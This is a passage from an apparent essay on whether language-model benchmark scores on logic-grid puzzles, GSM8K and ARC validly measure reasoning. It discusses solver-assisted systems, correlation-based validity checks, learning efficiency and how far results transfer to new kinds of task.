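1. "Reasoning" has a clear enough definition to tell which problems require it.
2. A model cannot do well on the test without reasoning.
3. The language model does the reasoning itself, without leaving it to a tool or recalling the answers.
4. Most wrong answers come from faulty reasoning, not from problems with reading, format or length limits.
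5. The test problems represent the whole range of problems that the claim covers.

Researchers often leave such premises unstated. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity. About 78 percent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

The third premise does not hold for the joined system because Z3 does the deduction. The fourth does not hold either, since most of the failures that Flamant and colleagues examined came from mismatched names or values. They call this a failure of "grounding", meaning that the model does not connect the words in a clue to the right names in the solver's language. Z3 can solve the puzzles in both tests, so the gap mainly reflects how well the system translates clues. The claim that the whole system, including Z3, can solve logic grids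 is easier to defend.

The untrained model's 37.5 percent is better evidence about reasoning, because that model had no solver and had to solve the grids itself. So a system's higher score can be weaker evidence about its language model.

GSM8K raises similar questions, although it doesn't involve a solver. Its problems test reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors. Other teams may not do this, in which case their scores measure a different mixture of skills. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 62 − 31 − 8 − 9, which the marking program would calculate. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but want a clearer argument from anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

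Researchers can check the fifth premise by comparing scores across tests. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (*convergent validity*). Scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*).

Such correlations are hard to interpret because larger models tend to do better on nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed many models' results on BIG-Bench Hard. The usual statistical method produced one dominant factor that seemed mostly to reflect model size, though it could be mistaken for general ability. Kearns proposes a method that accounts for size separately.

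Testing one model before and after training avoids this problem, because its size stays the same. The pattern of gains can then suggest what the model learned. For example, training on knights and knaves puzzles improved Yang and colleagues' model far more on competition mathematics than on other logic puzzles. If training had mainly improved logical reasoning, one would expect a larger gain on the other puzzles. The results fit better with the model having learned to give usable answers, though differences in difficulty between the tests could also contribute.

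### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Some researchers think no score on a familiar task can measure intelligence, however valid the test. François Chollet, who created ARC, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a measure of intelligence must account for the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has practised, and the system's prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize makes the same argument, noting that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at a task.

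By this standard, the joined system had a lot of help. Its prior knowledge includes Qwen3's original training and a complete logic solver, and its experience includes 400,000 puzzles. Extra practice also seems to have improved transfer. When Flamant and colleagues increased the number of passes from 20 to 40, the ZebraLogic score rose from 48.3 to 64.7 percent, though the first figure comes from a single run. More practice can therefore raise a transfer score without improving learning efficiency.

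To compare efficiency, researchers could train two systems from the same starting model on equal numbers of puzzles, then count how many examples each needs to learn a new type of clue. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with altered arithmetic is a partial example of this comparison. GPT-5 learned the altered rules much better than GPT-4o-mini did from the same worked examples. But the two models had been trained differently before the experiment, so GPT-5 may already have known more about such rules.

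Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The same doubt applies to reasoning, since a chess player who needed 20 years of practice may still reason well about chess. Learning efficiency matters most for claims about how a model will handle tasks it was not trained on, and much less for claims about what it can do now.

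### Does transfer matter if training is broad enough?

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a fundamental objection to their own project, which is that developers may train models on every common kind of task, so users would rarely need transfer. For example, a company that only needs to solve one publisher's logic puzzles has little reason to care how well its system solves another's.

The training results give the objection some support. Once Flamant and colleagues knew which clue types were missing, they added them, and the ZebraLogic score rose by more than 40 points. Zeng and colleagues found that training on more generators also improved scores on generators the models had not seen, so broad training may itself produce some transfer.

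But the developers have to know what is missing. Flamant and colleagues' first generator already had 19 clue types, and its in-distribution score of 96.1 percent gave no sign of a problem. Small omissions also matter more in longer tasks. If training covers 99 percent of the steps that users' tasks require, and the missing steps are scattered at random, about 40 percent of 50-step tasks will contain at least one unfamiliar step (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395). A model that can work out unfamiliar steps for itself would still finish many of these tasks, and transfer tests try to measure that ability.

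Spiesberger and colleagues want developers who rely on broad coverage to say so, because people usually read a test score as if the test problems were separate from the training data. Broad coverage also helps least with work nobody has done before, since developers cannot collect examples of it in advance.

The objection is also a reason to use a different kind of test. If the aim is to cover what users need, researchers should draw test problems from what users ask for, which neither GeneralZebra nor ZebraLogic does. Such tests are uncommon, since fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary language.
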